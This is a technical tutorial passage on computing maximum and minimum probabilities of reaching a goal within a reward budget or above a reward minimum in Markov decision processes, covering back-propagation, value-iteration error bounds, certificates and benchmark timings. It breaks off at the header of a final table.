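The policy consists of a table and a counter that starts at r. At each step, the controller looks up the action for the current state and counter value, takes it and subtracts its cost from the counter. If costs are random, the controller must observe the actual cost of each step, because the expected cost does not determine the next level. Where the maximum probability of reaching the goal within the remaining budget is 0, all actions are equally good by the program's objective, so the designer has to decide separately what the system should do.

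No policy does better than the one found by working backwards, even if it randomises or remembers the whole history. The values x(s, i) are upper bounds for all such policies in the unfolding, which offers the same choices as the original model, and the policy found by working backwards attains them. Hahn and Hartmanns state the result in terms of accumulated reward: for every reward-bounded property, some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the state and the reward so far. How the run reached its current pair doesn't matter, because the future probabilities and the remaining budget are the same.

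The counter takes at most r + 1 values, so 14 bits are enough for a budget of 10,000. The table is much larger because it needs an entry for every pair that a run can reach.

A finite-state machine that has to track the level in its own states can also become large. Ajdarów and colleagues study models whose counter can rise as well as fall between 0 and an upper bound r. In one of their examples, the best policy only has to distinguish the value 1 from all others, so its table is tiny. But a machine without access to the counter needs r − 1 memory states to detect when the counter reaches 1.

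### Breaking ties

Several policies often attain the same maximum probability, and some are much slower than others. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that crosses a slippery frozen lake with holes in the ice. On one grid, the model checker Storm returned a policy that maximised the probability of reaching the target but took 345 steps on average in successful runs. Another policy with the same probability took an average of 34.

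Their method finds the fastest of the optimal policies in two stages. It first removes all actions that are not tight and all states with value 0. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions. In the unfolding, the new probability of moving from (s, i) to (t, j) is

P(s, a, t) · x(t, j) / x(s, i), where j = i − rew(s, a).

For each tight action, these numbers add up to 1. If the policy is optimal, they are the probabilities of the next step given that the run will succeed. For example, when the driver takes the ferry with 5 litres, the probability of reaching the town becomes 0.5 × 1 / 0.9 = 5/9, and that of returning to the village becomes 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.9 = 4/9.

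The second stage minimises the expected number of steps in the rescaled model, where the optimal policies are exactly those that reach the goal with probability 1. A policy that may stay in a loop forever has an infinite expected number of steps, so the minimisation rules it out and no separate backward search is necessary. Both stages take time polynomial in the size of the unfolding.

On 100 random grids without a budget, Storm's policy took at least ten times as many steps as the fastest optimal policy in 69% of cases and at least 1,000 times as many in 23%. A budget limits the number of steps with positive cost in a run, but a policy can still take many unnecessary zero-cost steps.

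The planner can also break ties by minimising the expected cost of successful runs. If "stay" costs 1, for instance, the planner then chooses "go" at once instead of wasting budget first. Zero-cost actions need care here too, because Chatterjee and colleagues find that end components also produce wrong solutions to the equations for the minimum expected cost. Adding a sufficiently small cost to every step removes the free loops and breaks the remaining ties in favour of shorter runs.

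### Compact and tree-shaped policies

A table with millions of entries is hard for a person to check, but neighbouring levels often share the same action. The driver's whole table reduces to three rules: the driver takes the ferry with 2 litres, the pass with 3 or 4, and the ferry with 5 or more. With less than 2 litres, no choice can succeed.

Ajdarów and colleagues study policies of this kind, which divide the counter values into intervals and use the same rule throughout each interval. Their method can evaluate such a policy without listing every value. Within each interval, it keeps only the values reached by jumps of 1, 2, 4 and so on from either end, and combines the steps in between. It can also search for a good policy when the designer specifies the intervals or limits their number and length. If the intervals are too coarse, the best such policy can fall short of the optimum, and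 randomising may then help, as in their two-step example.

Decision trees can simplify the choice across states as well as levels. Each inner node of the tree compares one variable with a number, and each leaf gives an action. In the unfolding, the level is another variable. The driver's rules need two comparisons: if the level is at most 2, the driver takes the ferry; otherwise, the driver takes the pass if the level is at most 4 and the ferry if it is higher.

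Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, search for the best decision tree of limited depth. Their tool first finds the best policy in a larger class of policies. If this policy is no better than the best tree so far, the tool discards the class. Otherwise a logic solver checks whether a tree of the allowed depth can represent the policy. If none can, the tool splits the class and searches the parts. On a model with 1.5 million states, their method reduced an existing tree from 236 inner nodes to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance.

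When several policies are optimal, the choice between them also affects the size of the decision tree needed to represent the policy. In one experiment, a tree of depth 2 represented an optimal policy, while the policy that Storm computed did not fit into a tree of depth 5. Compressing the first optimal policy that a solver returns can therefore give a needlessly complicated tree.

Xiong and colleagues use the occupation measure to find trees for discounted rewards. Their method alternates between evaluating the current tree and solving an integer program for a better one. The program weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, so a poor choice in a frequently visited state counts for more. Each round finds the best tree for that round's program, but this does not guarantee the best tree overall.

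A simplified policy may have a lower probability of success than x(s₀, r), so the planner has to recompute it. Because the tree fixes the actions, the planner can find the exact probability by solving a system of linear equations over the pairs. Subtracting the result from x(s₀, r) gives the probability of success lost by simplifying the policy.

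## Solving the program one reward level at a time

Because rewards are never negative, the constraints on x(s, i) contain only variables of level i and lower levels. A solver can therefore find all values at level 0, then all values at level 1, and so on up to level r. This gives the same result as solving the single large program, because the smallest possible values at low levels also allow the smallest values at higher levels.

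### Back-propagation

Baier and colleagues call this procedure back-propagation. At level i, an action with a positive reward leads to a lower level, where the solver already has all the values. Its average is therefore a plain number, and only the best of these numbers matters for each state:

c(s, i) = the largest value of Σₜ P(s, a, t) · p(t, i − rew(s, a)) over all actions a in s with 0 < rew(s, a) ≤ i.

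Here p(t, j) is the finished value of state t at level j. If s has no such action, c(s, i) is 0. The program for level i is then:

minimise the sum of x(s, i) over all states s, subject to

- x(s, i) = 1 for every s in G, and x(s, i) = 0 for every s from which no run reaches G;
- x(s, i) ≥ c(s, i) for every other state s;
- x(s, i) ≥ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t, i) for every other state s and every action a in it with reward 0.

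This program has one variable for each state and at most one constraint for each state and each zero-reward action. A model with 1,000 states and a budget of 10,000 gives 10,001 programs with 1,000 variables each, instead of one program with about 10 million variables. Solving the smaller programs saves time because doubling the number of variables usually more than doubles an LP solver's running time. The total running time is still pseudo-polynomial because the number of levels stays the same.

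In the driver's village, the only zero-reward action is waiting, which does not restrict vᵢ. So vᵢ = c(village, i), and the solver compares the ferry with the pass once for each further litre. At six and seven litres the pass still gives only 0.8, so the solver uses the ferry's values. From v₄ = 0.8 and v₅ = 0.9, it gets v₆ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and v₇ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

Zero-reward actions take more work when they link several states in a loop. Take the start-up example from the tutorial by Forejt and colleagues, and suppose that starting up and the safe procedure (success 0.3, failure 0.1, otherwise back to the start) are free. Now replace the risky procedure with a thorough one that costs 1, succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails for good. With x for the start state and y for the state in which the system chooses, the constraints at level i are

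x ≥ y,  y ≥ 0.6x + 0.3,  y ≥ c.

At level 0, the thorough procedure would exceed the reward limit, so c = 0 and the solution is x = y = 0.75. From level 1 on, c = 0.8 and the solution is x = y = 0.8. At each level, x and y depend on each other, so the solver has to find them together.

Baier and colleagues limit this work to states that depend on one another. They draw a graph with an arrow from s to t wherever a zero-reward action in s can lead to t, and compute its strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of states in which every state can reach every other along the arrows. The start state and the choice state form one such group. Arrows between groups never form a cycle, so the solver can begin with groups that lead to no other group and use their values as constants in the groups that lead to them. Each group then has its own small program. The solver only has to find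 the groups once, because the zero-reward actions are the same at every level.

If the graph has no loops, every group is a single state and there is no linear program to solve. Each value is the largest of a few averages of values already computed, so each level takes one pass through the model. The graph never has loops when every action has a positive reward, for instance when the reward counts steps.

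Two further simplifications remove loops that do not affect the result. If a zero-reward action can return to the state it started from, Baier and colleagues divide the probabilities of its other outcomes by the probability of leaving that state. For example, an action that succeeds with probability 0.2, fails with probability 0.3 and changes nothing with probability 0.5 becomes one that succeeds with probability 0.4 and fails with probability 0.6. They also suggest merging all the states of an end component whose actions have reward 0, though their implementation did not do this. These states all have the same value because a policy can move between them with probability 1 without accumulating reward.

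### How many levels to keep in memory

The solver needs to store only the last w finished levels, where w is the largest reward of any action, because level i uses values only from levels i − w to i − 1. It can discard level j once it has finished level j + w. With 1,000 states, a budget of 10,000 and no reward above 50, it holds about 51,000 values at a time instead of 10 million.

The window is even shorter for many states, because only the actions that lead into a state matter. The pass has a reward of 3 but never leads back to the village, whereas the ferry does and has a reward of 2, so the solver can discard the village's value after two more levels.

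A planner who wants only the success probability for every budget up to r needs to keep just the start state's value from each level. To recover the policy as well, the planner must record an action for every pair, for instance on disk, before discarding the values. The zero-reward trap is easier to avoid here than in the full program. An action that attains c(s, i) leads straight to a lower level, so the backward search for useful tight actions only has to examine the zero-reward actions within one level.

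### Replacing the linear programs

Hahn and Hartmanns argue that linear programming does not scale to large MDPs and give three algorithms that work through the levels without it. All three assume that every reward is 0 or 1. This loses no generality, because a chain of three steps with reward 1 each can replace an action with reward 3. Level i then depends only on itself and on level i − 1.

Their simplest algorithm is back-propagation with value iteration instead of the LP solver. At each level, it copies the values from the level below to the outcomes with reward 1, then runs ordinary value iteration on the rest. It needs hardly more memory than solving the same model without a reward threshold.

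The other two algorithms remove the free steps from the model before considering any budget. For each state a run can be in just after collecting a unit of reward, one of them goes through the memoryless deterministic policies for the free steps that follow and computes where each policy collects the next unit. It then replaces those free steps with a single action per policy. The number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, so the algorithm relies on few of them leading to different results.

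State elimination produces a similar model by deleting the free states one at a time and connecting their predecessors directly to their successors. In the start-up example, it turns the free loop through the safe procedure into one action that succeeds with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 and fails with probability 0.25. After either transformation, every remaining step has a reward of exactly 1, so a reward threshold of r is a limit of r steps. State elimination increases the number of actions, however. If three actions lead into a free state that offers four actions, up to twelve combined actions replace it.

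*Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) applies state elimination to continuous-time models. The method divides time into short intervals, gives reward 1 to the states in which time passes and reward 0 to the others, and collapses the zero-reward states into the rest. Its algorithm requires a model without zero-reward loops.

The model checker Storm has had a related method since 2018. For each level, it copies the original model and changes every action that has a cost, so that the action ends the run and returns the value already computed for the lower level it would have led to. Reaching the goal returns 1. The maximum expected return is then the maximum probability of success at that level. Only the returned values change between levels, so Storm never builds the unfolding. The method also handles several costs, where a level is a combination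 of remaining budgets. *Multi-cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP* (2020) adds a search for sufficient budgets in that setting. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) is a current guide to using Storm from Python, from building an MDP to extracting a policy.

### Running times

Baier and colleagues compared back-propagation with the single large program on a protocol by Israeli and Jalfon. Processes form a ring, and each starts with a token. They pass tokens on at random until only one is left. The reward counts steps, and the task was to find the smallest number of steps within which the ring stabilises with a required probability, under some policy or under every policy. The computer had two 8-core 2.7 GHz processors and 384 GB of memory, and the time limit was 12 hours.

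| States | Required probability | Steps, some policy | Single program | Back-propagation | Steps, every policy | Single program | Back-propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 | 0.1 | 18 | 118 s | 0.03 s | 26 | 403 s | 0.16 s |
| 1,023 | 0.5 | 38 | 1,067 s | 0.05 s | 43 | 1,388 s | 0.09 s |
| 1,023 | 0.99 | 117 | 11,553 s | 0.14 s | 130 | 19,795 s | 0.15 s |
| 32,767 | 0.1 | 42 | over 12 h | 1.85 s | 61 | over 12 h | 3.78 s |
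| 32,767 | 0.5 | 89 | over 12 h | 3.85 s | 100 | over 12 h | 4.10 s |
| 32,767 | 0.99 | 270 | over 12 h | 11.42 s | 305 | over 12 h | 12.18 s |

On the smaller ring, the single program took between about 2,500 and 130,000 times as long as back-propagation. The comparison favours the single program in one respect, because its times cover only the program for the final number of steps, while the times for back-propagation cover the whole search for that number.

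In other respects, the test suited back-propagation unusually well. Every step had reward 1, so there were no zero-reward actions and back-propagation had no linear program to solve. The researchers solved the single program with lp_solve and switched off presolving, which simplifies a program before the solver starts its main work. Presolving can substitute values that are already fixed, which is much of what back-propagation does, so it might have narrowed the gap.

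A second test used much larger models, in which several processes compete for a shared resource to finish tasks before their deadlines. A turbo mode doubles the speed but triples the energy use. The aim was to find how much energy the system needs to complete a given number of tasks with a required probability. With five processes, the model had 6,079,533 states, and the answers lay between 242 and 301 units of energy. Back-propagation took between 1,058 and 1,262 seconds, or roughly four seconds per level. The single linear program for 301 units would have had about 1.8 billion variables, and none of the single-program computations finished within 12 hours.

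Hahn and Hartmanns tested their algorithms on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory and a 30-minute time limit. They raised the budget until the probabilities stopped changing. The following table shows some of their cases. The times exclude the time spent building the model without a budget, which was at most 26 seconds in these cases.

| Model | Budget | States with unfolding | States without | Value iteration by level | State elimination |
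|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network backoff, 7 hosts | 229 | 44.7 million | 206,000 | 6 s, 127 MB | 2 s, 409 MB |
| Network backoff, 9 hosts | 600 | not built in 30 min | 4.6 million | 425 s, 1.7 GB | 81 s, 6.6 GB |
| Message retransmission, 64 frames | 630 | 206.9 million | 0.4 million | 17 s, 137 MB | 205 s, 14.1 GB |
| Randomised consensus, 6 processes | 2,175 | not built in 30 min | 1.2 million | 1,383 s, 679 MB | 305 s, 11.9 GB |

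State elimination was faster than value iteration by level in three of these four cases but used more memory in all four. In the retransmission protocol, elimination raised the number of possible outcomes of actions from about 0.5 million to 153.7 million, and value iteration by level was about twelve times as fast. Enumerating policies used less memory than elimination but was slower in every case.

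The 2018 experiments with Storm compared the level-by-level method with unfolding on one 2 GHz processor core, with a two-hour limit. Among the runs that finished, unfolding used up to 36 GB of memory and the level-by-level method up to 5 GB. The level-by-level method was faster on most of the models, and its advantage grew with the budget. Unfolding was sometimes faster with small budgets because it can skip pairs that are unreachable from the start, while the level-by-level method computes their values too.

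These times are dated because computers and solvers have changed since 2018. More recent comparisons cover models without a budget, which is the kind of problem that remains at each level. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) report in *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* that most participants in tool competitions rely on variants of value iteration. In their own tests, with two model checkers and three sets of benchmarks, they find that value iteration, in particular the optimistic variant described below, is a sensible default, though other algorithms are preferable in specific settings. A planner who solves the budgeted problem level by level therefore has little reason to start with an LP solver, even though the linear program defines the answer.

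### Why value iteration can stop too early

In the tutorial's original start-up example, value iteration stopped with an error about one and a half times its tolerance. The error can be far larger, because many small changes may remain when iteration stops.

Suppose a free action succeeds with probability 0.003, fails for good with probability 0.001 and otherwise changes nothing. Repeating it eventually succeeds with probability 0.003 / 0.004 = 0.75. Value iteration starts at 0, and the first round adds 0.003. Each later round adds 0.996 times as much as the one before. With a tolerance of 0.001, it stops after 276 rounds and returns about 0.50. The error is about 0.25, which is 250 times the tolerance.

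Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, found the same effect in two widely used model checkers, Storm and PRISM. On a small MDP whose true maximum is 0.75, both returned 0.7248 with a tolerance of one millionth and 0.7497 with a tolerance a hundred times smaller.

In the budgeted problem, only loops of zero-reward actions can cause this error. Without them, one pass through each level gives the exact values, apart from rounding. Hahn and Hartmanns also use a similar rule to decide when a larger budget no longer helps. That rule can be wrong even without such loops, because the probability may rise by less than the tolerance with each extra unit of budget and still be far below its limit.

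Interval iteration is one of several ways to bound the error. It runs value iteration twice, from 0 and from 1. The true value lies between the two results, so the solver can stop when they are close and return the midpoint. In the example above, the distance between them is multiplied by 0.996 each round. To guarantee an error below 0.001, the distance has to fall below 0.002, which takes 1,551 rounds. On the small MDP that Quatmann and Katoen tested, interval iteration was correct but needed about 300,000 rounds.

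End components can stop the upper sequence from decreasing. In the example with the closed ferry, the sequence starts at 1 and stays there because the driver can wait. Solvers therefore merge each end component into a single state before they start.

Sound value iteration, the method of Quatmann and Katoen, gets tighter bounds from the same kind of computation. Take a model in which the policy is already fixed. After k rounds, let h(s) be the probability that a run from s has reached the goal, and let o(s) be the probability that its outcome is still open. Suppose that m is the undecided state with the highest true value u. A run from m that is still open after k steps is in some undecided state, from which it succeeds with probability at most u. Therefore

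u ≤ h(m) + o(m) · u,  and so  u ≤ h(m) / (1 − o(m)).

Although the state m is unknown, the solver can use the largest value of h(s) / (1 − o(s)) over all undecided states as an upper bound on u. Similarly, the smallest such value is a lower bound. The true value at s then lies between h(s) plus o(s) times the lower bound and h(s) plus o(s) times the upper bound.

The example has only one undecided state. After one round, h = 0.003 and o = 0.996, so both bounds equal 0.003 / 0.004 = 0.75 and the solver can stop. The speed-up is much smaller on larger models. Quatmann and Katoen extend the method to MDPs and report an average speed-up of about 20% over interval iteration on practical benchmarks.

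*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) observes that ordinary value iteration is usually close to the true values when it stops. The method runs value iteration, adds a little to every value and treats the result as a guessed upper bound. It then applies another round of value iteration to the guess. If no value rises, the guess satisfies the inequalities of the linear program and is therefore an upper bound. If the guess fails, the method continues from below with a smaller tolerance and tries a new guess later.

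In the example, ordinary value iteration stops at 0.502, so the guess might be 0.503. The next round gives 0.003 + 0.996 × 0.503 ≈ 0.504, which is higher than the guess, so the method rejects it. It accepts only guesses of at least 0.75. End components don't have to be merged beforehand, which saves memory, but a difficult model can require many guesses and take longer than with interval iteration.

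### How errors add up over the levels

The solver uses the values from one level as constants at the next, so errors can accumulate. If solving each level adds an error of at most δ, the values are off by at most δ at level 0, 2δ at level 1, and (b + 1) · δ at level b. To guarantee a total error of at most ε for a budget of b, the solver therefore needs a precision of ε/(b + 1) at each level. For a budget of 10,000 and a total error of one millionth, that is about 10⁻¹⁰.

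The requirement is less strict if every positive reward is at least several units. With 5 litres, for example, the driver passes through at most three village levels. In general, if every positive reward is at least d, a run visits at most b/d + 1 levels, so errors accumulate over at most that many levels.

A solver can also carry both a lower and an upper bound from level to level. Averages and maxima preserve the order of the values, so lower bounds at the finished levels give a lower bound at the next, and likewise for upper bounds. The gap between the two bounds at level b gives the actual uncertainty there, which may be far smaller than the worst case, but the solver has to store two numbers for every pair in the window.

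Rounding is a separate source of error that also affects models without loops. With i litres, where i is odd and at least 3, the driver's exact success probability is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5^((i − 3)/2). At about 110 litres, the chance of failure is so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the success probability to 1. This error hardly matters for a single trip, but it does matter if the question is whether the driver is certain to reach the goal. A search through the model's transitions answers that question more reliably than arithmetic.

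### What exact arithmetic costs

Exact fractions avoid rounding, but they get longer at higher reward levels. The driver's value with 1,003 litres is 1 − 1/(5 × 2⁵⁰⁰), whose denominator has about 150 digits. Every two extra litres add one binary digit on average, so higher levels need more memory and time even though the model stays the same.

Exact arithmetic slows value iteration the most, because each round makes the fractions longer. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reports this slowdown for a solver with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Policy iteration is better suited to exact arithmetic. It starts with some policy, computes its success probabilities from a system of linear equations, switches to better actions wherever there are any, and repeats. The fractions do not grow from round to round, because each policy has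 its own equations. In the level-by-level method, they still grow from one level to the next through the constants in the equations.

*Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (2012) explains that the dual simplex method, a standard linear programming (LP) algorithm, amounts to policy iteration. Each intermediate solution corresponds to a policy, and each step changes that policy. A planner can therefore get exact probabilities from an LP solver that supports exact arithmetic.

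Hartmanns and Kaminski judged in 2019 that exact methods were limited to relatively small MDPs because unlimited precision requires so much computation. The 2025 experiments of Chatterjee and colleagues were more favourable to exact methods. Exact policy iteration solved many models on which interval iteration with ordinary arithmetic failed, although the reverse was also common and neither method was best overall.

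### Certificates

Chatterjee and colleagues added their certificates to Storm so that the results of approximate solvers would also be certain, and measured the overhead. Each run had four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and a 15-minute time limit.

Exact policy iteration always produced valid certificates, while plain interval iteration often failed to because of rounding. It helped to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every operation, instead of rounding to the nearest number. It also helped to mix each new value with a share of the old one, which slows the computation but leaves a margin that absorbs rounding errors. The best version of interval iteration combined both changes, with a share of only 5% for the old value. Between them, this version and exact policy iteration solved and certified 396 of 447 test cases.

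Producing a certificate usually at most doubled the running time of exact policy iteration and made interval iteration take about 1.5 to 4 times as long. It typically took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually ran out of time above 10 million. The formally verified checker took a few seconds for 100,000 states and up to about 30 seconds for a million. During development, failed checks exposed bugs in the new code. However, the certificates apply only to the finished MDP, and the translation from a model description to that MDP remains unverified, so a mistake there would go unnoticed.

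For a budgeted problem, a certificate covers the pairs of the unfolding. A model with 1,000 states and a budget of 1,000 has about a million pairs, which these tools can handle. A budget of 10,000 gives about ten million pairs, and certification usually timed out at that size. A checker written for budgeted problems could read the certificate one level at a time, without holding all of it in memory, because the inequalities at level i involve only the levels in the window below it.

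Linear programs allow another kind of certificate. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) describes a checker for the results of exact LP solvers. The checker handled programs with tens of thousands of constraints, but the solver was more limited, as the exact mode of SoPlex could not find a rational solution for larger systems.

The alternative is to use a fast solver with floating-point arithmetic and use the dual program to bound its error. In the budgeted problem, values that satisfy the original constraints give an upper bound on the maximum probability, and flows that satisfy the dual's balance constraints give a lower bound. If an exact check confirms that both satisfy their constraints, the true maximum lies between the two objective values, whatever errors the solver made.

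Certificates also exist for questions about several properties at once, such as whether one policy can keep two risks low. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) provide such certificates for a broad class of properties of infinite runs in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*. They also search for the smallest part of a model sufficient to establish the result, so that people can see which states are responsible.

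## Requiring a minimum reward instead of capping it

In some tasks, reward is desirable, and the run must reach the goal with an accumulated reward of at least r. Suppose a robot collects samples on a riverbed and must bring them back to its base. The action "work" collects one sample and has reward 1, but with probability 0.1 the robot breaks down permanently. The action "leave" has reward 0 and takes the robot to the base. The problem is to find the maximum probability that the robot arrives with at least r samples.

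The maximum probability of reaching the goal falls or stays the same as the minimum reward r grows, because every run that reaches the goal with a reward of at least r + 1 also reaches it with at least r. When the reward is capped instead, the maximum probability rises or stays the same as the cap grows.

### The program for the maximum

The unfolding again has a copy (s, i) of every state s for every i from 0 to r, but the reward level i is now the reward that the run must still earn. Action a leads from level i to level max(0, i − rew(s, a)), because earning too much does no harm. A run succeeds when it is in a goal state at level 0. Baier and colleagues give this program:

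minimise the sum of all x(s, i), for every state s and every i from 0 to r, subject to

- x(s, 0) = the maximum probability of ever reaching G from s;
- x(s, i) ≥ 0 for every s and every i ≥ 1;
- x(s, i) ≥ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t, max(0, i − rew(s, a))) for every s, every i ≥ 1 and every action a available in s.

Ummels and Baier's linear program for a reward budget leaves out actions whose reward exceeds the remaining budget and gives a goal state the value 1 at every level. With a minimum reward, every action stays in the program, and a goal state has a fixed value only at level 0, because reaching the goal with too little reward is not a success. Level 0 is now the easiest level instead of the hardest, since the run has already met the requirement and only has to reach the goal. The ordinary linear program for reachability therefore gives the values at this level.

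As before, the smallest solution is the maximum probability because the unfolding is an MDP with an ordinary reachability problem. We again need the non-negativity constraint, here for states such as the one where the robot has broken down.

For the robot, x(river, 0) = 1, because it can leave at once. If it leaves at a level i ≥ 1, it ends up at the base with too few samples and earns no more, so x(base, i) = 0. Working gives

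x(river, i) ≥ 0.9 · x(river, i − 1).

The smallest solution is x(river, i) = 0.9ⁱ. The robot brings back at least three samples with probability 0.729 and at least ten with probability about 0.35. Under the best policy, the robot collects samples until the level is 0 and then leaves, since collecting one more would lower the probability of arriving from 1 to 0.9. As with budgets, some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the state and the level.

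Back-propagation also works with a minimum reward. *Trade-off Analysis Meets Probabilistic Model Checking* (Baier, Dubslaff and Klüppelholz) gives the smaller linear program for a single level. It subtracts the reward without stopping at 0, so anyone using it has to treat negative levels as level 0.

Rounding goes in the opposite direction to the capped case. If the minimum is not an integer after a change of units, the planner rounds it up. When rewards are approximate, rounding them down ensures that any plan that earns enough in the rounded model also earns enough in reality.

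### Does the goal end the run?

When a minimum reward is required, the probability of success can depend on whether the run stops at its first visit to the goal. Under a cap it doesn't, because the total reward is never lower at a later visit. Suppose a courier starts at the depot, which is also the goal. Each round through the town earns 1 and brings the courier back with probability 0.9. If the run stops at the first visit to the depot, it ends immediately with reward 0, so the probability of reaching the depot with a reward of at least 3 is 0. If the courier may pass through the depot and go out again, the probability is 0.9³ = 0.729.

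Baier and colleagues use the second convention, in which a run succeeds if it has earned enough at any visit to the goal. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, add up rewards only until the first visit. To use the first-visit convention in the program above, the planner sets x(g, i) = 0 for every goal state g and every i ≥ 1, and drops the other constraints on these variables.

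Assigning an infinite total reward to a run that never reaches the goal works for a budget, because the run then exceeds any cap. If the threshold is a minimum, however, such a run would meet every requirement, so the planner must separately require that the run reach the goal.

### Rewarding end components

The riverbed also has a sheltered bay, where working never causes a breakdown. Crossing to the bay earns nothing and succeeds with probability 0.6; otherwise the robot is lost. The robot can travel safely from the bay to the base. Working in the bay forms an end component with a positive reward, so a robot that gets there can collect any number of samples before it leaves.

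The program for the river now has one more constraint, x(river, i) ≥ 0.6. The maximum probabilities are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and about 0.656 for one to four samples, and 0.6 for five or more. A robot that needs at most four samples should work in the river, and one that needs five or more should cross to the bay at once.

Baier and colleagues turn this into a general test. Let C be the set of states in end components that contain an action with a positive reward. Let q(s) be the maximum probability that a run from s visits C and then reaches the goal. Then x(s, r) is at least q(s), however large r is.

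The proof gives a policy with three phases. The policy first heads for C in the way that attains q(s). It then circles in the end component until the run has earned r, which happens with probability 1. Finally, it follows the policy that maximises the probability of reaching the goal. Circling does not reduce this maximum probability, because it is the same for all states of an end component.

Conversely, a run that never visits C eventually stays in end components without rewards, so it collects no more reward. Under any policy, the probability of collecting r without visiting C therefore tends to 0 as r grows, and x(s, r) tends to q(s). If the planner requires a success probability of p, every minimum reward is attainable from s exactly when q(s) ≥ p.

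The test has three steps:

1. Compute the maximum probability v(t) of reaching the goal from every state t.
2. Find the end components and collect the states of C.
3. Give every state t in C an extra action that ends the run, with success probability v(t) and failure probability 1 − v(t), and compute the maximum probability of ending in success.

The result for s is q(s). All three steps take polynomial time and do not involve r. Planners who look for the largest attainable minimum by trying r = 1, 2, 3 and so on need this test, because otherwise the search may never end. The test also reduces the work of solving the linear program, since if q(s) = 1, then x(s, i) = 1 at every level i.

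Although the test runs in polynomial time, it can take longer than the rest of the computation. In *Advances in Symbolic Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM*, Klein, Baier and colleagues (2016) looked for the largest number of tasks a scheduler can complete within an energy budget. With six processes, the model had 7.9 million states. PRISM's engine that stores every state separately took 2,376 seconds, including 1,971 for the preliminary analysis. The engines that store the model as decision diagrams needed about 2 seconds for this analysis. Klein and colleagues suspect that the search for end components was implemented inefficiently, so the long time is probably weak evidence that the method itself is slow.

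A success probability that stays the same for every minimum can also mean that the model leaves out physical limits, since real robots wear out and run out of power even in a sheltered bay. If the model includes these limits, either the end component disappears or the planner needs a budget as well as a minimum.

End components that earn reward also create a new problem when the planner extracts a policy. At level 0 in the bay, working and leaving both preserve the value 1, so both are tight, but a policy that always works stays in the bay forever. With a budget, only zero-reward loops could keep a policy from leaving in this way. With a minimum, every loop can do so at level 0, because the level cannot fall further. Choosing the tight actions backwards from the goal avoids this problem too.

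### The minimum probability

Now suppose that a dispatcher chooses the courier's rounds. A round through the town earns 1 and brings the courier back with probability 0.9, while a round through the hills earns 2 and brings the courier back with probability 0.8. The courier wants to know the probability of earning at least 3 and returning to the depot, whatever the dispatcher chooses. For such questions, Baier and colleagues reverse the inequalities, with variables between 0 and 1:

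maximise the sum of all x(s, i), subject to

- x(s, 0) = the minimum probability of ever reaching G from s;
- x(s, i) = 0 for i ≥ 1 if some policy from s avoids G with probability 1, or if some policy from s avoids all positive rewards with probability 1;
- x(s, i) ≤ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t, max(0, i − rew(s, a))) for every remaining pair with i ≥ 1 and every action a available in s.

At the depot, x is 1 at level 0 and min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8 at level 1. At level 2 it is min(0.9 · 0.8, 0.8) = 0.72, and at level 3 it is min(0.9 · 0.72, 0.8 · 0.8) = 0.64. The worst dispatcher sends the courier through the hills twice. The best dispatcher chooses the town three times, which gives 0.729, so the courier's probability of success lies between 0.64 and 0.729.

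The minimum probabilities are the greatest solution, because the inequalities only limit the variables from above. Setting every variable in the third line to 0 also satisfies them, so the smallest solution would not give the minimum probabilities. The argument used for a budget also shows that no solution exceeds the minimum probabilities, but it must now cover runs that stay at some level i ≥ 1 forever. Such a run earns no further reward, so with probability 1 it enters a state from which a policy can avoid all rewards, and the second line gives such states the value 0.

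The second line is needed here too, as it was for the closed ferry. If the courier could also wait at the depot, the solver would return 0.64 without that line, even though the probability of success would be 0 if the dispatcher never sent the courier out.

As r grows, the minimum probability falls towards a limit, which is the minimum probability that a run visits the goal infinitely often while its reward grows without bound. For the courier this limit is 0, because some round eventually goes wrong. In general, the planner finds the limit by subtracting from 1 the maximum probability of reaching an end component that contains no goal state or no positive reward.

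### One budget and one minimum

Many tasks have both kinds of threshold. For instance, the robot may have to bring back at least u samples while using at most e units of energy. Both conditions must hold at the same visit to the goal. The robot fails if it first returns within the energy limit but with no samples, and later returns with enough samples but over the energy limit.

Baier and colleagues store the utility in the state and the energy in the level. A state of the new model is a pair (s, j), where j is the utility earned so far. The count stops at u, because further utility makes no difference. Write util(s, a) and en(s, a) for the utility and energy of an action. From (s, j), action a leads to (t, min(u, j + util(s, a))) with probability P(s, a, t). The new goal states are the pairs (g, u) with g in G. Only the energy budget remains, so the upper-threshold program applies. Its main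 constraint is

x(s, j, i) ≥ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t, min(u, j + util(s, a)), i − en(s, a)) for every action a with en(s, a) ≤ i.

The program has one variable for each combination of a state, a j from 0 to u and an i from 0 to e, so a model with n states has n · (u + 1) · (e + 1) variables. With 1,000 states, a minimum of 100 and a budget of 10,000, that is about a billion. Back-propagation splits them into 10,001 programs with 101,000 variables each.

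A small example leaves out the bay and gives the robot two ways to work. Quick work uses 1 unit of energy and breaks the robot with probability 0.1. Careful work uses 2 units and is safe. Both ways collect one sample, and leaving uses 1 unit. The robot needs two samples. With three states (river, base and broken down) and a budget of 5, the program has 3 · 3 · 6 = 54 variables. The table shows the values in the river state.

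| Samples so far | Energy 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
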